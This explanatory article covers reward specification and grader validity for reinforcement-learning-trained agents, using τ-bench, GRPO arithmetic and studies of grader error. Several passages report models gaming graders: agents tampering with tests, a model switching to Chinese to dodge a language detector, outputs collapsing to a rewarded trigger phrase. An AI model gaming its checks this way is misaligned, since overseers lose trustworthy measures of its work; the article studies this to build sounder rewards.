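# Reward specification for agent tasks: writing checkable rewards for steps and outcomes, and keeping them valid as tasks change

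## How an agent is trained on a scored task

Reward specification is the part of machine learning that involves deciding what a system will be scored on and writing the program or instructions that produce the score. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system attempts something and receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what people want, so rewarding the wrong thing tends to produce a system that does the wrong thing.

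Since 2024, AI companies have applied these methods to language models on a large scale. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The companies have since extended these methods to agents, language models that act through tools over many steps. An agent might fix a bug in a code repository, find the cheapest listing on a copy of a booking site, or file an expense report.

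### The parts of the loop

The environment is the set of software, files, data and tools that the agent acts in and changes. A task consists of an instruction, a starting state of the environment and a grader. An attempt, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one complete run of the agent on the task. The grader scores each attempt. It is usually a program, such as a set of software tests, but is sometimes a second language model with a list of criteria and occasionally a person. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, and the changed model produces the next batch.

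*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalises this. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, and the agent receives only a partial observation of it, oₜ. The agent picks an action aₜ, either text or a tool call, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Each step has a reward R(sₜ, aₜ), which may be zero, and training maximises the expected sum of these rewards over the attempt, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Older reinforcement learning on language models is the special case with a single step, in which the model gives one reply to one prompt and receives one score.

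### A shop assistant and an exchange

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. It includes a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent acts as the shop's assistant and has a written policy to follow and fifteen tools, seven of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer.

In one task the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from a delivered order: a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent must first find his record by email address, or by name and postcode. It then retrieves the order and searches the catalogue for replacements that are in stock. These steps only read from the database. Once the customer has agreed to the details, the agent calls the tool that writes the exchange.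 The policy allows one exchange per order, so both items must go into the same call.

Yao and colleagues present an attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o that goes wrong at this point. The agent identifies the customer, retrieves the order, finds a suitable keyboard, gets a clear yes from the customer, and submits an exchange for the keyboard alone. The order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the customer brings up the thermostat, the tool returns an error, and the agent passes the conversation to a human. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) shows a successful attempt at the same task, in which the agent settles on both replacements, asks for confirmation once, and makes one call with two item numbers.

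The grader is a short program that makes two checks. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one the correct exchange would have produced, and it checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the task requires. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product. The attempt that exchanged only the keyboard gets 0, and the one that exchanged both items gets 1.

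### From eight scores to an update

It is hard to tell from a single score of 0 or 1 whether an attempt was good for this agent on this task, so in group-relative training the agent attempts the same task several times. The algorithm then reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average and discourages those that scored below it. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

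Suppose the agent tries the exchange eight times and two attempts pass. The rewards add up to 2, so the group mean is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for each of the two passes, and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each of the six failures. The update raises the probability of the actions in the two passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other six. Other results for a group of eight work the same way:

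| Attempts that pass | Group mean | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43, so +0.75 and −0.25 become about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division because it biases the training, and the variant without it uses the plain differences in the table. Dividing also changes how much each task contributes to the total update. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems and very large groups, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that dividing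 raises the share contributed by very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

With or without the division, the first and last rows of the table give the algorithm nothing to work with. If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight pass. Bay and Yearick proved that for pass-or-fail rewards the size of GRPO's update on a task is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when they all agree. (Their proof covers the first update after the attempts come in, and sets aside some standard safeguards that limit how far the model can move.)

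Such silent groups are common. If each attempt passes with probability p, all eight attempts in a group get the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about 10% at p = 0.25 and 82% at p = 0.025. Bay and Yearick put the figure for their mathematics problems at 44%, using the success rates of one small open model. The figure can be higher for agents. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to call tools and found that up to 80% of the prompts produced no signal. The models had already mastered many of these prompts, and the researchers saved computation by skipping any prompt whose attempts had all been correct in the previous one or two passes through the data.

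Long tasks have the opposite problem. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) models a task as a chain of steps that must all go right. Under this model, an agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, so about 96% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success. The people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore choose tasks by difficulty. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

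Subtracting the mean also determines which grading errors do damage. Adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves every advantage unchanged, so a grader with a faulty goal database that fails all eight exchanges wastes the computation but does not change the agent's behavior. If a grader instead wrongly passes one of the eight attempts and fails the rest, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.875, and the agent learns from it as though it were the only good one.

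### Scoring the whole attempt or its steps

The exchange task uses a task-level reward, given once for the result of the whole attempt. Standard GRPO applies the advantage computed from this reward equally to every word and tool call in the attempt. In the failed attempt, the agent identified the customer correctly, retrieved the right order and found the right keyboard. If that attempt were one of the six failures above, all of those actions would get an advantage of −0.25, the same as the premature write that made it fail.

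GRPO also spreads credit for success evenly across the actions in an attempt. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes an attempt on a shopping benchmark in which the agent bought the right garment and then clicked to buy it again. GRPO reinforces that extra click as much as the clicks that completed the task.

A step-level reward is a score for a single action or turn. For the exchange, it might add a little for retrieving the correct order and subtract some for a write that omits an item the customer mentioned. Zhang and colleagues combine outcome and step-level rewards in one formula that gives one amount for completing the task, another for progress at a step, and zero otherwise. Step-level rewards can distinguish the agent's sound lookups from its bad write and give a signal even when every attempt fails, but someone has to decide what counts as progress.

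Partial credit still gives one score for the whole attempt, but the score can fall between 0 and 1. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, recommends it for tasks with several components, because a support agent that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit has to be assigned carefully. If the agent in the exchange example exchanges only one of the two items, the shop's policy blocks the other exchange, so half a point may well reward an outcome that is worse for the customer than if the agent had changed nothing.

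### The reward, the grader and the intended outcome

People often conflate the reward, the grader and the intended outcome. The reward is the number, and the grader is the program, model or person that produces it. The intended outcome is what the people who set the task want, whether or not the grader measures it. In the exchange, they want the customer to get the right keyboard and thermostat on terms the customer has agreed to, and they want the assistant to follow the shop's rules.

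The grader checks only part of this. Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could write the correct change to the database without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy. Rossi's task also lists no figures that the agent's messages must contain, so an agent could make the right exchange, promise a refund by the evening without authorisation, and still receive a reward of 1.

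A grader can also fail a good solution. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight booking in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

### Why an agent's work is harder to score than a sum

A program can grade an arithmetic problem by comparing the final answer with the correct one. An agent's task rarely has a single string to compare, and there is usually more than one way to complete it. The agent can verify Rossi's identity by email or by name and postcode, and it can look up thermostats and keyboards in either order. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Comparing final databases avoids that problem, but it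 requires the task to have exactly one correct final database.

τ-bench refined its tasks through repeated rounds of trial and rewriting. It ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined those that the agent rarely or never solved. Even so, four of the 40 failed GPT-4o attempts it reviewed came from a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instructions.

People leave out many details when they ask for something, and a grader's checks have to settle those details somehow. In one task, a simulated customer wants a full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting, but the shop has none in stock. It does have one with a white backlight for $244.91 and one with no backlight for $269.16. The customer's instructions say to take the one with no backlight. Without that sentence, either keyboard would be a reasonable choice, but the grader would still accept only one. Anthropic gives a plainer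 example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked one particular location.

An agent's results may also be in several places. Anthropic notes that a booking agent can announce a reservation that does not exist in the database, so a grader that reads only the agent's closing message can pass a booking that was never made. For agents that operate a whole computer, the grading scripts may have to inspect files, application settings, databases and the screen.

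A grader also needs to check for changes the agent was not supposed to make. If it checked only for the new keyboard and thermostat, it would pass an attempt that had also cancelled another of Rossi's orders. τ-bench catches this by comparing the entire database. AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks across nine apps, has separate tests for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Neither check covers effects outside the data it inspects.

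*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that correctness in an agent task depends on the instruction, the reference program, the grading code and the running environment together. Each part can look right by itself even when they mark good work as wrong together, so an audit of the data alone will miss some faults.

### One grader for training and for testing

Much of the public evidence about graders comes from benchmarks, but it is also relevant to training. Barber and Denain found that laboratories use the same kinds of environments and tasks for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking and for producing examples that a model can imitate. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. τ²-bench has official training and test sets, and *MemComposer* (2026) notes that tasks in the two sets can share a customer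 and an order.

An audit of a benchmark is therefore also an audit of a reward, or something very like one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorted 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures into real failures by the agent, errors by the grader, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to tell. A wrong mark changes a score when the benchmark is used for a leaderboard, but in training it helps determine what the agent does on later attempts.

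The inference has limits. That audit sampled only failures, so it could find good work that the grader rejected but not bad work that it accepted, and training would reinforce the bad work. Many training tasks are also private, and their graders may be better or worse than the public ones. Finally, an error rate measured on agents that never trained against a grader may not hold for an agent trained on its rewards over thousands of attempts.

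## What "verifiable" means and what it leaves open

A reward is verifiable if a stated procedure can compute it from an attempt, such as running tests, comparing two databases, or searching the reply for a string. It is valid if a higher score means the attempt came closer to the intended outcome. A reward of 1 whenever an order's status is "exchange requested" is verifiable but not valid, because it would have given full marks to the attempt that exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard but not the thermostat.

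The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" makes it easy to confuse a reward that follows a stated procedure with one that is accurate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader error and found a widespread assumption that such rewards are hard to game. They cite an audit of four set-ups of popular mathematics graders, which accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same correct answers rewritten in a different form. All four follow a stated procedure, but the strictest would penalize a model for almost half of those answers.

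The term also covers more than programs. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, separate rewards that come from rules, such as correctness checks, from rewards that a trained model produces. But Gupta and Joshi also count a model judge as a verifier if it compares an answer with a reference. They add that someone has to choose the intended outcome before anyone can identify an error. For example, if the aim includes sound reasoning, a right answer reached through a mistake is a false positive.

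### Outcome validity and task validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits validity into two conditions. Outcome validity holds when a passing score means the agent accomplished the task. Task validity holds when the agent can accomplish the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test.

Outcome validity fails when a software patch passes the tests without fixing the bug. Task validity can fail even when the grader checks the result correctly. Some of τ-bench's airline tasks involve a request that the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. The database is in the correct state, but the agent hasn't looked up a booking or read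 a rule. More thorough database checks would not help, because the fault is in the task. In training, such tasks would reward an agent for doing nothing.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, judges a reward signal by three qualities: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A signal is scalable if it takes few enough resources to produce in the quantities training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the grader's judgments hold up on varied and adversarial attempts, and continue to hold up as the agent improves. Faithfulness is therefore close to validity on ordinary attempts, while robustness is close to validity that lasts through training.

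The team claims that most existing graders have only two of the three properties: scalability, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness to exploitation. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges also scale well and can consider far more of it, but a stronger agent learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to fool, but there are too few of them to score thousands of attempts an hour.

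This classification is rough, and its labels are matters of degree. "Fairly robust" has limits, since the team's own agents tampered with tests. Judges aren't always faithful either. In one measurement reported by Gupta and Joshi, a model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers on a standard mathematics benchmark and failed 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based grader on the same benchmark passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of the right ones.

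### The arithmetic of grader error

Suppose a grader passes 5% of wrong attempts and fails 30% of right ones, and the agent truly succeeds 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The grader passes 140 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so 22% of the passes are wrong. The same grader looks much worse on a harder task:

| True success rate | Right attempts passed, per 1,000 | Wrong attempts passed, per 1,000 | Measured pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
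|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 25 | 37.5% | 7% |
| 20% | 140 | 40 | 18% | 22% |
| 5% | 35 | 47.5 | 8.3% | 58% |
| 1% | 7 | 49.5 | 5.7% | 88% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5% | 100% |

In the bottom row, an agent that cannot do the task at all still passes this grader 5% of the time, so the task would clear the 2 or 3% minimum pass rate that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees set when choosing tasks.

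On hard tasks, fixing false positives is also more urgent than fixing false negatives. At a true success rate of 5%, eliminating every false negative would lower the share of passes that are wrong from 58% to 49%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would lower it to 21%.

### Why training can survive a faulty grader

It may seem that an agent could not learn from passes that are mostly wrong. It can, as long as the errors are random. Write s for the true success rate, f for the false-positive rate and n for the false-negative rate. The expected reward is then

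s(1 − n) + (1 − s)f = f + (1 − f − n)s.

With the rates above, this is 0.05 + 0.65s. It rises with s whenever 1 − f − n is positive, that is, whenever right attempts pass more often than wrong ones. An agent can then increase its reward only by succeeding more often.

Group-relative training uses advantages, and the result is the same. At 5% true success, the average score is about 0.08. A right attempt passes 70% of the time, so its expected advantage is 0.70 − 0.08 = +0.62. A wrong attempt passes 5% of the time, so its expected advantage is 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03. The update reinforces the 47.5 wrong attempts that passed but discourages the 902.5 that failed. Because the grading errors are random, training discourages a given kind of mistake more than it reinforces it over time.

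*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) bases a theory of GRPO on the quantity 1 − f − n, known as Youden's index, or J. In their model, the share of wrong attempts shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and grows towards one if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive only slows learning, multiplying the number of training steps needed by roughly 1/J. By that rule, training with the grader above, which has J = 0.65, would take about one and a half times as many steps as training with a perfect one.

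To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the correct scores at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on the first try.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
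| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noise does not affect the final result is less certain, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The two runs at J = 0.3 also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The theory does not explain this, since it predicts faster convergence late in training when there are no false negatives.

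### When the agent can choose the error

The formula treats f as a constant. Suppose instead that the 5% comes entirely from a trick that always passes. One wrong attempt in twenty uses it, and every other wrong attempt fails. If 20% of attempts truly succeed, the trick appears in 4% of all attempts. The overall error rates and J are unchanged.

The expected reward is now 0.7s + h, where h is the share of attempts that use the trick. An honest agent that never makes a mistake earns 0.7, while an agent that always uses the trick earns 1. In the first update the average score is 0.18, so the trick has an advantage of +0.82, compared with an expected +0.52 for a genuine success. Once the measured pass rate rises above 70%, a genuine success is expected to score below average, and training begins to discourage it. If the agent ends up using the trick every time, the false-positive rate has risen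 from 5% to 100%, and J is negative.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They trained two small models on long sums of decimal numbers, with a grader that was correct except for faults they had planted. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. In other runs, the grader also passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

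The difference depended on the quality of the work that came with the word. A model that opened with "Certainly" then did the sum as usual, while one that wrote "python" produced something resembling code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this as "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse attempts containing a trigger would score than their group under a perfect grader. Triggers that were common at the start and came with bad work led to collapse. Common triggers that came with good work led to a plateau, because soon every attempt passed and the model had nothing left to learn from. Rare triggers that came with bad work usually faded.

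Error rates measured before training therefore predict little about how well training will work. In another run, the grader accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, and accuracy reached a plateau. Accepting only answers on one side halved the range and lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot consistently. A grader that rejected every correct answer written in English began with a false-negative rate near 100%, but it only delayed learning. One model got around it by switching to Chinese, and the other by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

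### Natural errors

Real graders make errors that are neither random nor planted. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared several patterns of error on short Python problems. When they inverted all the scores in a randomly chosen 20% of groups of attempts, the trained model ended within 1 percentage point of the result without added errors, although the loss could be nearly 3 points given the uncertainty. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so with 20% of groups inverted, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its usual size. Inverting the scores of individual attempts did more damage at a rate of 10% than inverting whole groups did.

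They then replaced the tests with a model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The best average score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge had a single run, and the judges differed in both the number and the kinds of errors they made.

A wrong program that passes a weak set of tests once will pass it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained pairs of small models on 250 programming tasks. One model in each pair was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred automatically generated ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives from one model family and found that a little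 under half the reward went to code that was wrong. The rest went to code that the stricter tests had rejected because of quirks in those tests.

The rate of false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The models seem to have received undeserved reward without learning to exploit the false positives. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

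Wrong reference answers do more harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined a well-known result that a model can learn mathematics almost as well from incorrect reference answers as from correct ones. At least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were correct. With those removed, the trained model scored 8 to 10% lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The incorrect answers were a model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors that the model was already inclined to make. Five algorithms meant to cope with noise or stabilise training did not help. Human errors had a similar effect. In a random sample of 600 database queries from a popular dataset, 62% needed correction, and models trained on the uncorrected versions scored 5 to 12% lower.

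These results suggest asking whether an agent can find and repeat an error before asking how common the error is. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from their 58 studies. In one example, an unmodified model judge tended to reward the opening phrases of a reasoned answer, and after training against it, 94% of a model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". No simple account of noise explains another result they describe. Random rewards, which have a J of zero and from which a model should learn nothing, raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, but models from other families improved little or got worse.

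The evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics and short programs. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none studied how grader errors affect an agent's training over many steps. An agent with a file system and a network connection has many more ways to exploit a grader than a model solving a math problem, so results from mathematics may overstate how much grader error an agent's training can tolerate.

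### Is checking easier than doing?

A general argument for expecting rewards to keep pace with agents is that checking work takes less skill than producing it, so a program, a person or a weaker model can score work it could not have done. On this argument, the gap persists as tasks get harder, so graders can keep scoring agents that have become more capable than they are, and training on those scores improves the agents further.

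The argument is strongest where the goal is completely written down. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could have found. But it shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove.

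The Qwen Team argues that stronger models and better tooling have made it easy for coding agents to generate complex solutions, and that checking whether a solution does what the user wanted has become the harder job. Checking is hard partly because users specify their intentions incompletely, and often discover what they expected only when they see a program that violates it. The team's training tasks come from changes to public code repositories, where the real requirement may depend on offline discussions or project conventions that the written instruction omits. Training also rewards an agent for exploiting any difference between the grader and the user's intention, so the difference grows. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve.

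The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide every interesting property of what programs do. This was just as true when agents were weak, so it cannot show a reversal. The team also doesn't compare the effort of checking with that of doing. Its case rests on the gap between what is specified and what the user intends, and that argument is persuasive. Running tests is still far easier than writing the program, but passing them doesn't establish that the program does everything the user wants.

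Better models may also make better auditors. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 to find correct answers among the "incorrect" ones, and a final manual check of 100 cases found no errors by the judge. The Qwen Team built an auditing agent that reads a task's instruction, explores the code and inspects the tests. Compared with human annotations, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was above 90% for judging whether the instruction was clear and about 75% for judging whether the tests matched it. The second score was 81% when the agent also had worked examples and the reference solution. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two of three coding benchmarks and left the third about the same.

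Those auditors examined answer keys and tests, which do not change in response to the audit. Catching a strong agent's errors is a different problem, and the evidence on it is less encouraging. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one experiment, a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Zhang cites a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at most halve the number of human-checked labels needed. In Zhang's own small trial with two leading models, each was poor at recognising its own wrong programs when those programs had passed the tests.

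The disagreement is therefore about whether auditors improve at least as fast as mistakes become harder to spot. An auditor has some advantages even if it is no more intelligent than the agent, because it can see the reference solution, run the code and take as long as it needs. These advantages shrink when tasks become too open-ended to have a reference solution.

### What a reward on steps cannot express

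All of this assumes that the right reward exists and is only hard to compute. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning theory. A Markov reward is given at each step and depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier.

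One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. In an office version, an agent handles a case in two steps, and at each step it can message the customer or not. The customer should get exactly one message, at either step. The state records which step the agent is on, but not what it did before.

Let the reward at step one be a for sending and b for holding back, and at step two c for sending and d for holding back. The four possible behaviours then earn:

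| Behaviour | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Send, then hold back | Yes | a + d |
| Hold back, then send | Yes | b + c |
| Send twice | No | a + c |
| Never send | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four numbers can therefore make each acceptable behaviour earn more than each unacceptable one. Raising the reward for sending makes it more attractive to send twice, while lowering it makes sending nothing more attractive.

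The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on the past. A grader that counts the messages at the end of the attempt can give a reward of 1 for exactly one message and 0 otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. Researchers often define the state more broadly for language models. Pan and colleagues, for example, define it as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. A step-level grader that reads the whole transcript can distinguish a first message from a second, which it may not be able to do from the current screen alone.

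Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic behaviours, some set of reward numbers can characterise it. In the office task, one number could count the messages sent and another the times the agent held back, and the agent would need at least one of each. But group-relative training needs a single score, and turning the two counts into a pass or fail still requires looking at the whole attempt.

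Abel and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a Markov reward for a task when one exists, provided the designer can describe the environment completely. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

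## Grading the end result by program

Programs usually grade a finished attempt in three ways: answer matching for text answers, state comparison for databases and file systems, and software tests for code the agent has written. All three take little compute to run thousands of times, but each checks only part of the result and tends to make different kinds of errors.

### Matching an answer

Answer matching is for tasks in which the agent must answer a question. The program compares the agent's reply with a stored answer, and the strictness of the comparison largely determines which grading errors the program makes.

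Whole-string matching requires the reply to be identical to the stored answer, so it mainly produces false negatives. If the stored answer is "63 minutes", a reply of "1 hour 3 minutes" fails. Substring matching checks only that the reply contains the stored answer. It tolerates extra words, but it also passes "it is not 63 minutes" and a reply that lists every duration from one minute to ninety. Very short answers make these false positives more likely. Zhu and colleagues describe τ-bench tasks whose required text is as trivial as "4".

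Some graders extract the answer with a parser that may require a format nobody told the agent about, such as the word "Answer:" before the result. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that such hidden assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. They recommend stating the format in the instruction, so that failing to follow it counts as the agent's mistake.

Numerical answers need a tolerance small enough to reject plausible wrong answers. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built professional tasks that depend on private conventions, which the agent can learn only from a short document. One convention is to divide by a baseline of 235 instead of 240. For a count of 100, the two baselines give 0.4255 and 0.4167. The graders' typical tolerance of 0.0001 separates these answers, but a tolerance of 0.01 would accept both.

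An answer check can also hinder training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained agents on τ-bench in *MUA-RL*, removed its check for required figures in the agent's messages because they had observed that it kept the models from learning to use the tools correctly. But without that check, if a task asks only for information, any attempt that leaves the database unchanged gets full marks, even if the agent never replies.

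The training still worked to some extent. Zhao and colleagues trained on all 165 original τ-bench tasks, so their gains on that benchmark are weak evidence. Telecom tasks are a better test because they were not in the reinforcement learning data. The largest model solved 24.8% of them before a warm-up stage of imitation, 19.3% after it, and 28.3% after reinforcement learning.

### Comparing the final state

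State comparison checks what the agent's actions left in storage, such as database records, files and settings. τ-bench compares the entire database. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and WebArena, which uses copies of websites, check only the parts of the state relevant to the task. *Agent-Diff* (2026) grades by the difference between the starting state and the final one. Each of its 224 tasks, in areas such as scheduling, messaging and file management, has a contract that specifies what this difference should be.

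Only actions that write to the database can affect a grader that compares its final state. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared τ-bench attempts with successful reference attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. They conclude that agents fail mainly at the writing steps. But the grader contributes to this pattern, because a redundant lookup cannot change the database.

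Comparing every result with a single reference tends to produce false negatives, since many tasks have more than one good result. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, has a similar problem when it compares query results. In one task, the query must return details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, returning either one or both is defensible, but only one of these results matches the reference.

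Checking only selected fields tends to produce false positives, because the agent can do damage elsewhere. The chosen field may also be a poor sign of success. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack vulnerable websites, and in one attack the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated performance by 32.5%.

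A state comparison is also unreliable when its answer key is wrong. In one τ-bench retail task that Cuadron and colleagues examined, the key requires exchanging an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the key includes a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows one only after a change or cancellation and the customer wants neither. A reward based on that key would train the agent to give away money against the rules. Zhao and colleagues trained on all 50 airline tasks, 24 of which have known faults in their grading or specification, according to Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

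### Running software tests

Tests check what a program does when it runs. Each task in SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, is built from a bug report in a public code repository and the patch that fixed the bug. The grader uses two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so they check that the agent fixed the bug. Pass-to-pass tests pass with or without the reference patch, so they check that the agent broke nothing else. An attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes, so an agent that changes nothing always fails.

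Tests don't check behaviour they do not exercise, so incorrect solutions can pass (false positives). Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library, where a function that fits a curve through x and y values mishandled missing data. The test used data with x and y missing from the same rows. One agent's patch passed this test by dropping missing values from x and y separately and raising an error if the lengths then differed. The patch therefore crashes when only x has a missing value. If x is missing in one row and y in another, the lengths still match, and the patch fits a curve through mismatched pairs.

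Tests can also be stricter than the instruction, which leads them to reject correct solutions (false negatives). Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected a task that asked for a PostgreSQL query but whose tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) reduce this risk in four ways in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long coding tasks. They derive the instruction and the tests from the same source wherever possible, such as the published specification of a programming language. They test almost entirely through the program's external interface, so a correct solution does not lose marks for an unusual internal structure. They often give the agent sample checks so it can confirm its reading of the instruction as it works, while keeping most of the grading tests hidden. Finally, expert engineers compare each instruction with its tests before a task enters the benchmark.

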